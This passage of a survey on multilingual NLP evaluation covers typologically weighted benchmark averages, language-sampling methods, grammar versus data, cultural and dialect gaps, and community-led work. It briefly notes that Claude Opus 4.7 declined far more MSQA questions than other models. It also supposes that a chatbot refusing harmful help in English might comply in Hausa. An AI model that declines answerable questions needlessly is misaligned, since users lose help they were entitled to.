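Researchers who cannot add languages can still change how they average scores. An ordinary average gives every language the same weight, so if most languages have similar grammars, that kind of grammar dominates the result. Ploeger and colleagues examined this in XTREME-R, a widely used collection of ten test sets that together cover 50 languages. They grouped the languages by whether they inflect words mainly with prefixes or suffixes, averaged the scores within each group, and then averaged the groups.

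None of the ten test sets in XTREME-R has a strongly prefixing language, and strongly suffixing languages are the majority in all of them. Giving each group equal weight lowered the average in most cases.

| Test set | Model | Languages | Ordinary average | Groups weighted equally | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tatoeba (matching translated sentences) | XLM-R | 41 | 77.3 | 64.9 | −12.4 |
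| Mewsli-X (linking names to encyclopedia entries) | mBERT | 11 | 38.6 | 27.3 | −11.3 |
| UD-POS (labelling parts of speech) | mBERT | 38 | 70.9 | 64.4 | −6.5 |
| XNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) | XLM-R | 15 | 79.2 | 76.5 | −2.7 |
| XQuAD (answering questions) | XLM-R Large | 11 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 0.0 |
| TyDiQA (answering questions) | mT5 | 9 | 81.9 | 83.7 | +1.8 |

The large drops are unusual. Ploeger and colleagues compared 25 combinations of model and test set. The average fell in 21 and rose in the other four, with a median change of −2.4 points. All four drops of more than nine points were on Tatoeba and Mewsli-X.

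Averages that weight typological groups equally can depend on very few languages. In Mewsli-X, ten languages are strongly suffixing and average 41.1 with mBERT. The eleventh is weakly suffixing and scores 13.5. Weighting the two groups equally gives an average of (41.1 + 13.5) ÷ 2, or 27.3, so one language counts for as much as the other ten together. That language may score badly because of its inflection, its script, its small share of the training data or something peculiar to the test, and we can't tell which when it is the only one in its group.

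Tatoeba has the same problem. Its only weakly prefixing language, presumably Swahili, scores 31.3 with XLM-R, while the 28 strongly suffixing languages average 82.1. Prefixing seems unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the only weakly prefixing language in TyDiQA, presumably Swahili again, scores above the average with all three models. With mT5 it reaches 87.2, the highest of any group.

The published figures also have a small flaw. When a test set includes languages with no recorded inflection type, the calculation seems to treat them as one more group, although the described method excludes them. For Tatoeba, removing that group raises the new average only from 64.9 to 65.2.

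The size of the correction also depends on the feature used to group the languages. When Ploeger and colleagues grouped the same languages by word order, the largest drop was about 4.5 points, and the average for labelling parts of speech with XLM-R Large rose by 2.5 points. Each feature in Grambank would give a different corrected average, and none is the true one, since there is no obvious reason to weight a rare kind of inflection as heavily as a common one. Regrouping is more useful for finding gaps, such as the lack of strongly prefixing languages, than for producing a better overall score. A reader learns more from each group's score and the number of languages in it.

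### Samples of 20 languages against the full average

In the later experiments, Ploeger and colleagues used each method to draw 20 languages from a much larger set with available scores, then compared each sample's average score with the average over the whole set.

The largest test used Taxi1500, in which a model assigns each Bible verse to one of six topics, such as faith, sin or violence. The verses are the same in every language, so scores can be compared across languages. Of the languages in Taxi1500, 1,506 are also in Grambank. Ploeger and colleagues also tested translation into English with NLLB-200, Meta's 2022 translation model. They used the 89 FLORES-200 languages written in Latin script, so that differences in writing systems would not affect the comparison.

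The table gives accuracy in per cent for the four Taxi1500 models and BLEU for translation. The random figures are averages over ten draws.

| Method | mBERT | XLM-R Base | XLM-R Large | Glot500-m | NLLB-200 (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | 39.7 | 56.8 | 59.7 | 54.6 | 46.6 |
| Random | 14.3 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 16.8 | 34.7 |
| Random, spread over families | 12.7 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 10.8 | 32.7 |
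| Random, spread over genera | 13.5 | 11.0 | 10.3 | 12.9 | 33.0 |
| MaxSum | 12.7 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 30.1 |
| MaxMin | 13.7 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 13.9 | 31.5 |
| **All languages** | **13.7** | **11.0** | **10.1** | **14.4** | **32.7** |

The experiment's most useful result is that the convenience sample greatly overstates a model's general multilingual ability. Its scores are too high by 26 to 50 accuracy points on Taxi1500 and by 14 BLEU points on translation, while every other method comes within five points of the full average on every model.

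The case for MaxMin over random sampling is much less clear. Averaged over ten draws, samples spread over genera come closer to the full average than MaxMin does for both versions of XLM-R and for translation. MaxMin comes closer for mBERT, where it matches the full average exactly, and for Glot500-m.

That comparison makes the random methods look better than they would be in practice, because a researcher would draw only one sample and might be unlucky. Judging from the variation that Ploeger and colleagues report, a single sample spread over genera would typically miss the full average by about 2.8 points for XLM-R Base and 1.0 BLEU point for translation, while MaxMin missed by 2.8 and 1.2. For mBERT and Glot500-m, a typical single draw would miss by about 1.3 and 3.4 points, and MaxMin came closer. But MaxMin always selects the same languages from a given list, so its results come from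 one sample per list, and some of the good and bad ones may be luck.

Random sampling is a better way than MaxMin to estimate the average score across a list of languages, and the sample should be as large as is practical. A random sample has no built-in bias, so over many draws its average would settle on the average for the whole list, although with only ten draws it can still be off by a point or two, as it is here. MaxMin deliberately selects more unusual languages than a random draw would, which pulls its average away from the full one if systems score differently on unusual languages. Diverse sampling should be better at finding kinds of grammar that a system cannot handle, but comparing averages does not test that.

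MaxSum, the method meant for worst-case estimates, gives the lowest average in every test or ties for it. But its translation average is only 2.6 BLEU points below the average for all 89 languages, so it is a poor estimate of the worst case. A developer looking for the languages where a translation system fails would probably do better to start with those that have the least training data.

Ploeger and colleagues also split 1,000 Bible verses in 571 languages with the tokenisers of mBERT, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and Phi 4, and counted the pieces in each verse. All four tokenisers produced considerably fewer pieces for the convenience sample than for the average language, while the MaxMin sample came close to the average and had a similar spread. This is further evidence against convenience samples, and it covers newer models. Because the comparison did not include random samples, it does not show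 whether choosing languages by grammar helped.

### Languages in the training data

The Taxi1500 scores are also strangely low. Random guessing among the six topics would be right about 17% of the time, and all four models average less than that over the 1,506 languages. A model can do worse than guessing if it gives nearly the same answer for every verse and that answer is an uncommon topic. In most of these languages, then, the models' answers probably had almost nothing to do with what the verses meant.

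That is unsurprising, because XLM-R learned from 100 languages and mBERT from about the same number. A model of this kind may do well in a language it learned from and fail in most others, whatever their grammar. A rough calculation shows how far this could explain the results. Suppose that XLM-R Base scores 56.8 in every language it knows, as in the convenience sample, and 7.7 in every language it does not, as in the MaxSum sample. If k of the 1,506 languages are known, the full average is

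7.7 + (k ÷ 1,506) × (56.8 − 7.7)

This equals the actual average of 11.0 when k is about 101.

The same assumption predicts how much the averages of random samples should vary. Each known language raises the average of a 20-language sample by 49.1 ÷ 20, or about 2.5 points. A random sample would contain between one and two known languages on average, and chance differences in that number would give the sample averages a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. Ploeger and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.9.

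The fit is partly luck. Some of XLM-R's 100 languages are probably not among the 1,506, and the model surely handles some languages better than others. The same calculation gives about 118 handled languages for XLM-R Large and only 56 for mBERT. Still, a calculation that ignores grammar can account for the average and its variation quite well. It may also explain why samples spread across families score lower than simple random ones, since they include fewer languages from large, well-documented families such as Indo-European, and so fewer that the models handle.

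On this account, XLM-R Base's scores of 13.8 on the MaxMin sample and 7.7 on the MaxSum sample may differ only because two or three of the MaxMin languages happened to be in the training data. The grammatical differences between the samples may have had no effect on the scores.

Scores this low also make the full average a poor way to compare models. Glot500-m ranks first and XLM-R Large last on the full average, but XLM-R Large ranks first on the convenience sample. XLM-R Large is probably the best of the four in the languages it can process. Its low average elsewhere may reflect only which topic it predicts by default when it cannot process the verse. A developer would learn more from separate figures for how many languages a model works in and how well it works in them.

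The translation test avoids most of this problem, because NLLB-200 supports about 200 languages, including nearly everything in FLORES-200. The convenience sample still scores 14 BLEU points too high. But NLLB-200 was trained on much more text in some languages than in others, and Ploeger and colleagues acknowledge that similarity to English may also affect the scores. The usual test languages have more data, more related languages with data, and grammars closer to English, so any of these could explain their advantage.

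### Separating grammar from the amount of data

One way to separate the effect of a language's structure from the effect of how much training text it has is to train a model for each language on the same amount of text and see whether a gap remains. Arnett and Bergen did this in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* They compared two broad types of language, agglutinative and fusional. Agglutinative languages such as Turkish string together endings that mostly carry one meaning each, while in fusional languages such as Russian, one ending often carries several.

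One study began with 1,989 small language models covering 252 languages, trained on matched numbers of tokens. It measured each model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among when it predicts the next token, so lower is better. The models did worse in agglutinative languages, even after the study adjusted for language family.

The evidence gave little support to poor tokenisation as a cause, though it had seemed a likely one. Tokenisers split words between stem and ending more often in agglutinative languages (66% of the time) than in fusional ones (53%). Agglutinative text split into about 3.5% more tokens, but token count did not predict perplexity.

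Arnett and Bergen then examined a second set of models, whose developers had given more training data to languages that need more bytes for the same content. These models had an average perplexity of 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, a difference that was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077). From this result, they concluded that data, not grammar, causes the gap.

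Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) dispute this in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*. (Poelman and de Lhoneux also worked on the survey and the sampling framework.) The paper's main objection is that too much changed between the tests. The second set of models covered different languages, and their tokenisers had larger vocabularies and were trained on more text. Any of these changes could have narrowed the gap. Only three languages appear in all three of Arnett and Bergen's tests, which examined where tokenisers cut words, how efficient tokenisers are, and the amount of data.

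A non-significant result also does not show that the gap has gone. Perplexity was still 8% higher for agglutinative languages. If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would turn up in about one of every 13 repeats, so the result is weak evidence of a difference.

Perplexities in different languages may also not be comparable, even for translations of the same text. Poelman and colleagues illustrate this with a Spanish question that can be translated into English as "Do you know how to play chess" or "Can you play chess". An English model might have a higher perplexity on the first translation than the Spanish model has on the original, and a lower one on the second. The translator's choice would then determine which language looks easier.

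They also object that the correction for bytes may remove some of the effect of grammar. A language may need more bytes because of its script, which has little to do with grammar, but also because its words are long, as agglutinative words tend to be. Giving Turkish more text because its words are long compensates for its grammar, so if the gap then closes, grammar may have been part of the cause. This is the most damaging objection because a cleaner version of the same experiment would not resolve it.

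Poelman and colleagues propose isolating the effect of the amount of data by training pairs of models that share a language, tokeniser, design and test text. One model in each pair would train on the standard amount of text and the other on the adjusted amount. Until somebody does this for many languages, Arnett and Bergen's study supports the view that data matters a great deal, but not the stronger claim that grammar has no effect of its own.

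Poelman and colleagues also suggest how grammar could matter. They counted how many different tokens can follow a given token within a word, using the same European Parliament debates in 21 languages. The average was 2.1 for English, 4.0 for German and 7.1 for Finnish. More possible continuations should make prediction harder, though they did not test this against model performance. The counts also don't clearly separate fusional from agglutinative languages, since Lithuanian, which is fusional, averages almost the same as agglutinative Estonian (both about 6.3).

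Another approach is to study large existing models and control statistically for the amount of data. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, studied translation into 124 languages. They found that the target language's grammar still helped predict the quality of NLLB-200's translations after they accounted for script and amount of data. For Tower+, a newer translation system built on a general language model, fewer grammatical features had a significant effect.

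Hirak and colleagues provide the best evidence here that grammar matters in large translation models, but they could adjust only roughly for the amount of training data. They could not work out how much text NLLB-200 had learned from in each language, so they used the amount in a version of Common Crawl instead. Where that estimate is wrong, some of the effect of data remains in the results and can be mistaken for an effect of grammar, because grammar and the amount of data are correlated. In addition, eight of their measures of word structure were available for only 33 languages.

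Artificial languages avoid the problem because a researcher can change the grammar while keeping the content and the amount of text the same. Hirak and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bisazza and others, who gave English flexible word order and case endings. When training data was scarce, the altered versions were harder for translation systems to learn than ordinary fixed-order English. If that holds for real languages, grammar and data are compatible explanations, since an unusual grammar would do little harm in a language with plenty of text and much more in one with hardly any.

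MaxSum and MaxMin cannot by themselves show whether low scores come from grammar or from a lack of data, because they ignore how much data a language has. Judging by Joshi and colleagues' count of neglected feature values, a sample chosen for rare features will mostly contain poorly resourced languages. A researcher could instead run either algorithm separately within each resource class. If scores fell with grammatical distance from English among languages with similar amounts of text, grammar would be a likely cause. The comparison would need well-resourced languages with complex word structure, such as Finnish and Turkish, and poorly resourced ones with little inflection, such as Nigerian Pidgin.

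## Culture, local knowledge and dialect: what grammatical databases leave out

Even a sample of languages that perfectly separated the effects of grammar from those of data would test only how well a system handles a language's structure. People also ask software about school fees, funerals and medicines, and they need answers that fit where they live. Typological databases are little help in testing whether a system gives such answers, because grammar and culture vary separately.

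### One language in several societies, one culture in several languages

*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that a patient in Buenos Aires, a doctor in Madrid and a health worker in a village in Oaxaca, Mexico, might all ask the same medical question in Spanish. They largely share a language but differ in their beliefs about health, local clinical rules and available treatments. A grammatical database has at most one entry for Spanish (Grambank has none), so it cannot distinguish between the three speakers.

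Neighbours can also share a way of life while speaking very different languages. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) gives the Nordic countries as an example of a fairly homogeneous culture that spans several languages. Swedish and Danish are close relatives, but Finnish belongs to another family. It has about fifteen cases and no articles, whereas Swedish has articles and almost no case marking on nouns. In Luxembourg, a single society uses three official languages for different purposes. French is the language of the law, according to *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025).

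MaxSum and MaxMin, the algorithms that pick languages with dissimilar grammars, could select both Swedish and Finnish but would never select Spanish twice. Yet Spain and Mexico may well be the more informative pair for a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot gives suitable medical advice.

### Four dimensions of culture

Hershcovich and colleagues divide the influence of culture on language technology into four dimensions. The last column of the table gives a judgement of how much of each dimension a list of grammatical features could capture.

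| Dimension | What varies | Example | What a grammatical vector could register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic form and style | How people express something | An offer of help phrased as a command is polite in Polish and rude in English | A little |
| Common ground | The concepts and knowledge people share | A Danish *kop* may be a cup or a mug | Almost nothing |
| Aboutness | What people want to talk about | Reviews of beer mean little where nobody drinks it | Nothing |
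| Objectives and values | What people consider good or acceptable | Some cultures forbid alcohol, so beer reviews may offend | Nothing |

Grammar reflects part of the first dimension because some languages mark politeness in their words, as French does with *tu* and *vous*. A yes-or-no feature can record that this distinction exists, but not whom a French speaker addresses as *vous*. Similarly, Polish and English would get the same value for a feature that records whether a language has commands, but they differ in when a command is polite. A chatbot has to account for this difference to avoid sounding rude.

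Common ground depends mostly on vocabulary and general knowledge, which Grambank doesn't cover. Hershcovich and colleagues mention MaRVL, a 2021 image dataset for which native speakers from several non-Western cultures chose the concepts. About a quarter of these concepts had no counterpart in WordNet, a large database of English word meanings.

Beer reviews are a standard test for software that detects whether a text is positive or negative. Passing this test in 50 grammatically diverse languages would not show whether a system works on the subjects that speakers of those languages write about. Researchers' values also affect what they build. For example, translation researchers aim for fluent output, but users may care more about whether they can understand it.

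### Measuring cultural knowledge apart from language skill

Many multilingual tests are translations of English ones, and their questions still reflect the culture they came from. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) measured this in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects that developers often machine-translate to test other languages. They had 200 annotators examine 50 English questions from each subject, 2,850 in total, and mark those that required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. At least three annotators judged each question, and a label was kept if at least half of them applied it.

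By this test, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive. Of the labels for a specific culture, 86.5% were for Western culture and 1.1% for African culture. Almost three-quarters of the Western questions concerned the United States. A good score on a Yoruba translation of MMLU therefore partly reflects a model's knowledge of American history and law.

Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models on the sensitive and neutral questions separately, and compared each ranking with the one for the whole sample. The sensitive questions produced 5.7 changes of rank on average, and the neutral ones 3.4. Some of this difference arises because neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them must resemble the overall one. The ranking on sensitive questions is also noisier, because there are only about 800 of them. A comparison with 800 randomly chosen neutral questions would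 show more clearly how much culture matters.

Another approach is to write new questions in each language. For *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of 11 languages used local sources to write 1,064 questions, each with one short, checkable answer. The subjects include history, beliefs, customs and idioms. The main score combines a model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it tried to answer. The table gives results for five of the 21 models.

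| Model | English | French | Chinese | Thai | Japanese | Questions declined, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.9 | 79.7 | 56.8 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 44.5 | 58.5 | 48.0 | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.1 | 67.8 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 35.5 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.4 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 16.9 | 42.0 | 38.8% |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro (high) | 53.3 | 48.0 | 55.7 | 30.9 | 27.6 | 3.1% |

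The scores for different languages are hard to compare, because the Thai questions are easier than average and the Japanese ones harder. Comparing models within a language is safer. Doubao, which the Chinese company ByteDance makes, trails GPT-5.5 by 5.5 points in English and by 27.6 in Thai, but leads by 11.2 in Chinese. A model's command of one culture is evidently a poor guide to its command of another. (Several of the benchmark's authors work at ByteDance.)

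Chen and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.7 as collapsing in Chinese and Thai, but it declined far more questions than any other model. Its predecessor scored 43.9 in Chinese, and it seems unlikely that the newer model lost most of its knowledge of China. A greater tendency to decline questions is a more plausible explanation. When Opus 4.7 did answer, it was right 64.5% of the time across all languages, compared with 56.1% for GPT-5.5. A user may well prefer no answer to a wrong one, especially since most of the models were typically right only 20% to 50% of the time even when they reported more than 90% confidence.

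The models scored low mostly because they lacked the knowledge, not because they misread the questions. In a smaller test, translating the questions into English raised the score only from 21.1 to 25.5, and letting models search the web in the original language raised it to 25.9. The researchers found direct evidence in English for just 43 of the 913 non-English questions. But the questions are deliberately hard, and their writers reviewed and sometimes replaced those that three existing models usually got right, so an ordinary user would probably get wrong answers less often than these scores suggest.

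In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) separated language from culture by changing one while holding the other fixed. They used short questions about everyday life, such as the age at which children start preschool. They asked 500 questions for each country or region, in both English and the local language. They also asked the American versions in each of the other languages.

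When asked in Spanish, seven of the eight models did better on questions about the United States than on the same kinds of question about Spain. The gap was only one point for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (82.0 against 81.0), but 15.6 points for Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model (74.5 against 58.9). Both sets of questions were in Spanish, so poor Spanish cannot explain the difference. The American questions may have been somewhat easier, and the models are now old. Still, the strongest model's small gap suggests that better models may remove most of the difference for a country as well documented as Spain.

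The language of the question mattered too. On average, the eight models scored 8.8 points higher on questions about China when asked in Chinese rather than English, and 15.7 points higher on questions about Indonesia when asked in Indonesian. On questions about Iran, they scored about one point lower in Persian than in English. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), however, found that models usually answered best in English, followed by other Western languages, even when the question was about a country where people speak another language.

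These findings may be compatible. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) argues that a model may have better access to local knowledge in the local language but also understand that language less well, so a raw score mixes the two effects. Suppose a model answers 80% of culturally neutral questions correctly in English and 60% in Swahili, but 50% and 45% of questions about Tanzania. English's lead shrinks from 20 points to 5 when the questions are local, so Swahili seems to help the model find what it knows about Tanzania. *The Masked Advantage* corrects for the weaker understanding of the language with a statistical model that also accounts for differences in question difficulty.

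A user who asks in a local language gives the model a hint about where they live. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that models use different cultural information when someone asks the same question in different languages. This helps when a language belongs mainly to one society. Spanish is spoken in many countries, so the language alone doesn't identify the user's country, and a health worker in Oaxaca may get an answer meant for Madrid.

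### Values

Knowing a place's customs is different from reflecting its people's values. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that are better at a language also come closer to its speakers' values. They asked six models, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, to imagine surveying a group of people on topics such as work, family and religion. For each topic, they calculated the share of imagined respondents in favour and compared it with real answers from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

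For Google's Gemma models, better language skills correlated with closer agreement in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, the correlation was positive in English, negative in Dutch, and not statistically significant in Danish or Portuguese. Five of the six models were closer to American than to Dutch values when they answered in Dutch, but none was closer to American values when answering in Portuguese.

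This is fairly weak evidence about any particular language, because each family had only three models and their answers were unstable. When the wording varied, a model's imagined shares changed much more than the shares in repeated samples of real people. A model's consistency predicted its agreement with the surveys better than its language skill did. The highest correlations with the surveys were only about 0.4. The study still shows that writing good Dutch does not guarantee that a model agrees with local values.

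Whether a model should match local opinion is also debatable. Hershcovich and colleagues point out that cultures contain attitudes that harm some of their own members, so a developer cannot both respect every value and remove every prejudice. A model that reproduces Danish opinion gives the right answer when asked what most Danes think of abortion, but a woman who asks for advice about her own pregnancy may not want the majority's view.

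### Language modelling bias and epistemic injustice

Some differences between languages appear in vocabulary rather than grammar. *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2024) uses the term language modelling bias for technology that, by design, represents or processes some languages less precisely or efficiently than others, making it harder for their speakers to communicate. The definition covers dialects and the speech of particular social groups. Collecting more text can fix a shortage of data, but correcting a design flaw requires changing the design.

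The main example is the word "brother". Hungarian speakers normally use one word for an elder brother and another for a younger one, and rarely use the general word, *fiútestvér*. Leading translation systems turned "My brother is three years younger than me" into a Hungarian sentence that means "My elder brother is three years younger than me". They made the same mistake in Japanese, Korean and Mongolian. By 2024, the systems had added correct versions as second or third suggestions.

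Bella and colleagues measured the problem with an earlier test of Google Translate on 50 English sentences containing words for relatives. The test scored how far the meaning of each translated word was from the correct one, so lower is better. The average was 0.34 for Russian, 0.38 for Japanese, 0.90 for Korean, 1.06 for Hungarian and 1.12 for Mongolian. But Japanese also distinguishes elder from younger brothers, and its score was almost as good as Russian's. So a missing word does not always lead to poor translation, and some of the gap may come from differences in the amount of data.

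They summarise such gaps by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by their mean, which gives 0.49 here. The result depends on whether the scores measure accuracy or errors. If a system is right 95% of the time in one language and 99% in another, the result is 0.03, but the same performance expressed as error rates of 5% and 1% gives 0.94. Figures for different tasks are therefore comparable only if the tests count the same thing.

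Multilingual dictionaries show more clearly how a database's design can create bias. The first version of the Open Multilingual Wordnet links words in many languages through a list of English meanings. Swahili distinguishes raw rice (*mchele*) from cooked rice, but the English list has only "rice", so the database cannot keep the two apart. Bella and colleagues measured the share of correct links between words that each database could represent, using 32 concepts in nine languages. The first version could represent 68% for English and about 50% for the Asian languages. The second version fixed most of the problem by not tying its shared meanings to any one language, and its figures ranged from 86% to 92%. More Swahili text would not have fixed it, because the list of meanings would still have been based on English.

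Helm and others argue that language modelling bias leads to epistemic injustice, which wrongs people as knowers. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, who introduced the term, distinguishes two forms. Testimonial injustice happens when people give someone's word too little weight. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) applies this idea to models that rank contributions lower or mistranslate them because they are not in a dominant language. For example, a search engine might rank pages lower because they are in Quechua. Helm and others are more concerned with hermeneutical injustice, which happens when people lack the shared concepts to make an experience understood.

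The argument about hermeneutical injustice starts from the fact that developers build many tools around concepts that have English words. Speakers of other languages then have to simplify what they mean to fit the tool, which leaves out ideas without an English equivalent, so outsiders who rely on it never encounter them. The developers often don't know the language and so miss the loss, and its speakers have little power to make them correct it. On this view, adding more languages to the same design can spread the injustice, because it brings more people into a system that cannot express what they mean.

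One can object that Swahili speakers have words for raw and cooked rice and understand the difference. The gap is in the software, whereas Fricker was mainly concerned with people who lack the concepts to make sense of their own lives. Translating cooked rice as raw rice is a silly mistake, and calling it an injustice seems too strong. The argument is more convincing when someone with power relies on the translation. An asylum seeker may seem to be lying if a cousin mentioned in one interview becomes a brother in the translation of the next. The speaker then loses credibility because the software lacks a concept, which is closer to testimonial injustice.

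### What existing benchmarks test

Few benchmarks would reveal such failures. In their audit of multilingual benchmarks, Uppadhyay and colleagues counted each language in each of the 242 datasets as one instance. They found that 56% of instances were translations from English, 36% were original material in the language, and 8% were partly adapted. An English test translated into 40 languages counts 40 times under this method, while an original Hausa test counts once, so translations probably make up a smaller share of the datasets themselves. Still, the 56% is a fair description of the benchmarks available in a randomly chosen language.

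Original questions also don't guarantee cultural depth. Someone can write a quiz in Hausa from Wikipedia articles without learning much about life in northern Nigeria. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that datasets about sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia were most often grounded in local culture, largely because of projects led by local communities. Datasets in European and East Asian languages relied most on translation, so a language with plenty of data may still lack culturally suitable tests.

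Datasets that covered more languages tended to be less grounded in any culture, mostly because of cost. Once a test exists in English, a developer can add a language by paying for a translation, which costs little if a machine does it. Original questions need local writers, sources and reviewers for each language. For example, *Global MMLU* covers 42 languages with translated questions, while *MSQA* covers 11 with original ones. Adding languages for typological diversity makes this trade-off worse unless the budget also grows.

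Low-resource languages get few kinds of test, and almost never safety tests. In the class of languages with the least data, 29% of testing is for translation, 25% is for text classification, such as by sentiment, and about 1% is for safety. Across all languages, the audit found only about 25 instances of safety testing, almost all in better-resourced languages. Of 23 recent model releases, only four reported any safety tests in languages other than English.

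Gaps in safety testing seem more serious than the lack of cultural trivia. A chatbot that refuses in English to help someone poison a neighbour may comply in Hausa, and a developer who has tested only English would not find out. What counts as dangerous also varies by country. A phrase that is harmless in one may incite violence in another, and a safety test translated from English would miss this.

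Another risk of translating tests is that a model trained on the English questions and answers can also score higher on the translations. The audit checked seven recent models for signs of this by comparing their scores on original questions with their scores on paraphrases. It found signs in 67.9% of the combinations of model and language for PAWS-X, an older translated test, but in 2% or less for several newer benchmarks. However, another model writes the paraphrases, and it may write worse ones in low-resource languages. This would make the results less reliable for the languages that have the fewest other tests.

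### Dialect: the case of Moroccan Arabic

Joshi and colleagues put Arabic in their best-resourced class, but that ranking fits written Standard Arabic much better than the language people use at home. Moroccans learn Standard Arabic at school and read it in the news. In daily life, most of them speak Moroccan Arabic, or Darija, and many speak an Amazigh (Berber) language.

Standard Arabic and Moroccan Arabic differ in grammar as well as vocabulary. To say "I did not go", Standard Arabic puts a negative word before the verb (*lam adhhab*), while Moroccan Arabic adds *ma* before the verb and *-sh* to the end of it (*ma mshitsh*). The word for "car" is *sayyara* in Standard Arabic and often *tomobil*, from French, in Moroccan Arabic. Moroccans also commonly write messages in Latin letters, with digits for some Arabic consonants and no single accepted spelling.

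A grammatical database that gives Moroccan Arabic its own entry can record the negation, but not the borrowed words, the spelling or the habit of switching to French mid-sentence. Two varieties of Arabic are also much more alike than Arabic and Japanese, so a sampling algorithm that avoids near-duplicates would rarely choose both. Yet a Moroccan user needs a comparison of the two varieties, because it would show how much of a system's skill in Standard Arabic carries over to Darija.

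Dialect can affect how well a model works. Hershcovich and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which a model for Algerian Arabic detected positive and negative opinions better than general Arabic and multilingual models did. Algerian and Moroccan Arabic are close, so a similar result for Moroccan Arabic would be unsurprising. But the study covered one task with small models, and current models learn from far more informal text. Somebody would have to test them in Moroccan Arabic to know whether a specialised model still helps.

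The benchmarks described above barely cover dialect. Only about 0.5% of the culturally sensitive questions in *Global MMLU* depended on dialect alone, and these were about varieties of English. Spanish has the same problem on a smaller scale. Hershcovich and colleagues note that its grammar differs considerably between Spain and Argentina, but a well-known Spanish language model did not treat the two varieties separately.

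Dialect can also help a model infer which culture is relevant. Someone who writes in Darija is very probably Moroccan, while someone who writes in Standard Arabic could be from any of about twenty countries. If a chatbot handles Darija badly, Moroccans have a reason to switch to Standard Arabic or French, and the chatbot then loses this cue to their culture.

### Are measures of culture any better?

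Defenders of choosing languages by grammar can reply that measures of culture are crude too. Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, reviewed more than 50 papers and found that researchers usually approximate culture with something easier to record, such as country, language, food or survey answers. The review also cites a survey of 105 benchmarks for cultural alignment, which found that the benchmarks concentrated on majority populations, dominant languages and whole nations, and paid much less attention to cultural minorities.

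The experiments above have this weakness. Annotators for *Global MMLU* chose from a list that had "African Culture" as a single option. *MSQA* gives one score for Spanish, so, like a grammatical database, it does not distinguish speakers in Madrid from speakers in Oaxaca. Rystrøm and colleagues treated a question in Danish as coming from a Dane, but acknowledge that this works badly for languages like Portuguese, since values in Portugal and Brazil differ.

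The format of a test can also change its result. Bagheri Nezhad describes work in which open-ended questions led to different conclusions from multiple-choice ones, because a model could express partial knowledge or give a plausible answer that was missing from the fixed options. Questions with one correct answer work much better for facts about a festival than for how to comfort a grieving neighbour, on which people in the same village may disagree.

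Grammatical databases do have advantages. Linguists broadly agree on how to record whether a language has articles, and the answer will probably be the same in 20 years. There is no comparable list of features for culture, and customs can change within a generation. *MSQA* avoids the problem of change by allowing only questions whose answers stay the same, which rules out much of what people need to know, such as how to enrol a child in school this year.

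These advantages make grammar easier to measure, but they don't make it a substitute for culture. In even a crude comparison between countries, several models showed more knowledge of American life than of Spanish life when answering in Spanish, a gap that no measure of grammatical distance could have revealed.

Researchers could also apply the sampling methods to survey data. The value surveys that Rystrøm and colleagues used cover 92 countries, so each country could have a vector of answers, and MaxMin could pick countries whose answers are far apart. Sweden and Finland would then no longer count as two very different cases in a benchmark, if their answers are as similar as one would expect. This approach would still represent a Kurdish speaker in Istanbul by the average answers in Turkey. A country's views on work and religion also may not predict whether a chatbot can correctly say what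 to bring to a funeral there.

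## What speaker communities contribute and what has been shown to benefit them

Developers can also ask people in a particular place what they need from software, or help them build it themselves. Many researchers now recommend this, especially for Indigenous and other small languages. Speakers clearly notice mistakes and needs that outsiders miss, but it is much harder to say whether the resulting technology has improved many people's lives.

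### Bird's case against treating languages as data

Bird (2020), in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, criticises an approach he had followed for years, in which linguists record an endangered language and engineers train software on the recordings, in the hope that the software will help the language survive. After 25 years of such work, Bird finds little evidence that documenting languages has done much to save them. He adds that technologists do not systematically test whether their tools help. A language survives mainly because children learn it from older people, and a speech recogniser does not obviously make that more likely.

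Bird also objects on moral grounds. Many Indigenous languages declined because governments suppressed them. Australian policy, for example, denigrated Aboriginal languages, and children were punished for speaking them. If outsiders now decide that these languages need saving, choose the method and take the recordings away, they are again overruling the people the languages belong to.

Bird finds this attitude in ordinary research habits. In "zero-resource" research, software must discover a language's sounds and words from recordings alone. One speech scientist asked a linguist for recordings and translations but had no use for the linguist's transcriptions, dictionary or list of sounds. Bird replies that every language has at least a wordlist, and there may well be speakers to ask. Engineers also want transcripts that keep every stumble, while speakers often prefer to leave behind a polished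 version of a story. Even the phrase "unwritten language" implies that writing is missing and that text-based tools should come next.

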